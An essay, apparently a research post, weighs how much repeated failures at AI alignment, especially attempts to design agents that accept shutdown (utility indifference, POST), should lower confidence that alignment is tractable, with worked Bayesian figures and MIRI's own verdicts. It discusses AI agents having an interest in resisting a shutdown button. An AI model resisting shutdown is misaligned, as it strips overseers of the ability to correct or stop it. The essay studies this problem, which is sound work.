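Discounting a run of failures doesn't imply that the conclusion drawn from them is false. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA is the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes and the absorption of ultraviolet light. But all six relied on one method of purifying the substance, and critics replied that the purified samples could have contained as much as 5% protein without the tests detecting it. The critics were right that six agreeing tests were not six independent confirmations, but the substance was DNA. Someone who thinks alignment is intractable could likewise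 be right but have weaker evidence than it appears.

A dispute about scientific models shows the strengths and limits of this kind of evidence. In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued that modellers should become more confident in a result when they can derive it from several models with different false simplifications. They required the simplifications to be independent, so that deriving the result with one would not change modellers' estimate of the chance of deriving it with another. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that this condition isn't credible. The models have a common core, so deriving the result from one makes it more likely that the next will give it too.

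*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts the objection but argues that it is less damaging than it seems. If the result still holds when modellers replace a simplification, that simplification wasn't responsible for it. Finding this out justifies slightly more confidence in the result, and doesn't require independence. High confidence, however, requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result.

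The same distinction applies to failed attempts. After ten failures, an eleventh under the old assumption lowers estimated tractability from 0.317 to 0.311. If the eleventh team instead relies on an unrelated assumption and still fails, the estimate falls to 0.290. The first kind of failure adds little to what was already known, but the second lowers the estimate more because it makes it less likely that the old assumption was to blame. Harris's objection is therefore a serious problem for the claim that the failures show alignment to be nearly hopeless, but it does little to weaken the claim that they are somewhat discouraging.

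### Counting the shutdown attempts

The attempts to design an agent that accepts shutdown share more than an assumption. Armstrong's utility indifference and the version by Soares and colleagues both start from an expected-utility maximizer, and both try to cancel its interest in the button by adjusting its utility function. We can add this shared method to the model. Suppose that, even if expected-utility maximization is a sound starting point, there is only a 50% chance that adjusting the utility function can work at all. However many versions fail, the odds of tractability then never fall below

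0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

of what they were, so a probability of 0.5 never drops below 0.41.

A proof that the whole method can't work would reach 0.41 in one step and also stop there. Soares and colleagues proved something narrower about their own formula. Their result makes further variants less promising, but it is little evidence about agents of a different kind.

Thornley's First Theorem also covers many agents that don't maximize expected utility. Some of the old designs would therefore have failed even if they hadn't assumed expected utility maximization, and a critic who blames every failure on that assumption discounts those failures too heavily. Agents trained with POST are meant to escape the theorem, so if they fail once developers train them for demanding work, that failure should count for more than another failed version of utility indifference.

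All these failures are also direct evidence about shutdown, and they bear on alignment only to the extent that it needs an agent that accepts shutdown. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* makes the general point that hopes for alignment can be "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes might be enough. For example, someone who thinks an AI could be safe because it shares people's values will see the shutdown failures as weaker evidence about alignment than someone who thinks every safe design needs an off switch.

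### Weak attempts and shared assumptions

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that MIRI's failed search was too small an effort to show much. In the model, this means that s is low. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success even under a sound assumption, ten failures would lower the probability of tractability from 0.50 to 0.47, about as much as one failure of an attempt with a 20% chance of success.

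The shared assumption hardly matters in this case. Ten such failures count as 9.6 independent failures of equally weak attempts, because teams that would probably have failed anyway give little reason to doubt the assumption they shared. If each attempt instead had a 50% chance of success under a sound assumption, no number of failures would count as more than about 2.6 independent ones. "They hardly tried" and "they all made the same mistake" are both good reasons to discount a run of failures, but applying one in full leaves little reason to discount further for the other.

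The two replies also lead to different recommendations. People should put more effort into the same approaches if the attempts were weak, but that effort would be wasted if the attempts shared a false assumption.

### How likely was success to begin with?

Since the starting probability matters so much, part of the disagreement about alignment is about t. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) begins by pointing out that people have often solved technical problems that looked impossible, and it treats alignment as one more technical problem. It adds that the problems MIRI worked on had been neglected, so generations of researchers had not already tried them and failed.

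*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives a good reason not to rely heavily on that record. Researchers in most fields choose problems that seem just within reach, but people chose alignment because it was important, and nobody checked beforehand that it was soluble. The success rate in other fields will therefore be too high an estimate for alignment. Christiano makes this point even though he thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic.

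The 2021 post also warns against trusting a feeling of impossibility. People are bad at noticing which parts of a subject they don't know, so someone who thinks hard about a problem and finds nothing may feel that there is nothing to find. The missing piece may look relevant only after they give up an assumption they didn't know they were making. In the discussion below the post, the author lists several results that surprised other researchers, who hadn't thought such things were possible even in principle. One was a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. These examples are useful, but nobody has counted the cases in which the researchers' doubts were justified.

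### MIRI's verdict on its own research

In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Four years later, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research more broadly had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI still supported some of this work, but thought extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

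This is a judgement about speed, and so about whether the problem can be solved in the time MIRI expects people to have. MIRI's researchers had more evidence than a count of failures, because they could observe how fast their own work was going. But they only observed progress within particular framings of the problem, and a better framing might allow faster progress. Somebody would first have to find and develop that framing, though, and Refine's result of none out of five suggests that this is slow too.

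The judgement of people close to the work is itself evidence. One reason for hope in the 2021 post was that MIRI's researchers thought the problem could be solved and would drop their line of research if its chances seemed too low. The post's author first wrote this for friends in 2018, called the list heavily filtered evidence, and had become more pessimistic by the time it was published. MIRI has since done roughly what the post said it would do if the chances looked poor. Anyone reassured by its earlier optimism should therefore be worried by its later pessimism, though a few colleagues with similar views count as closer to one opinion than to several.

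MIRI's policy can also still make sense if the failures are discounted. In the worked example, even an endless run of failures leaves a 29% chance that the problem is tractable, which means a 71% chance that it isn't. Someone who believed those numbers could consistently want both new technical approaches and a halt to AI development while people look for them.

### From very hard to impossible

A claim that alignment is impossible needs support other than a run of failures. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* argues that even ten thousand failed attempts would become irrelevant as soon as one succeeded. That is true, but it doesn't show what to expect beforehand. Ten thousand serious and independent failures would leave almost no chance that the problem was tractable with that sort of effort. If the failures instead shared an assumption,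 as in the worked example, the chance would be the same 29% as before.

Physicists reject a new design for a perpetual motion machine because energy is conserved, not because earlier designs failed. Conservation of energy rules out machines nobody has thought of yet, including those that share no assumption with the earlier ones. People who compare safe advanced AI to perpetual motion would need a similarly general argument.
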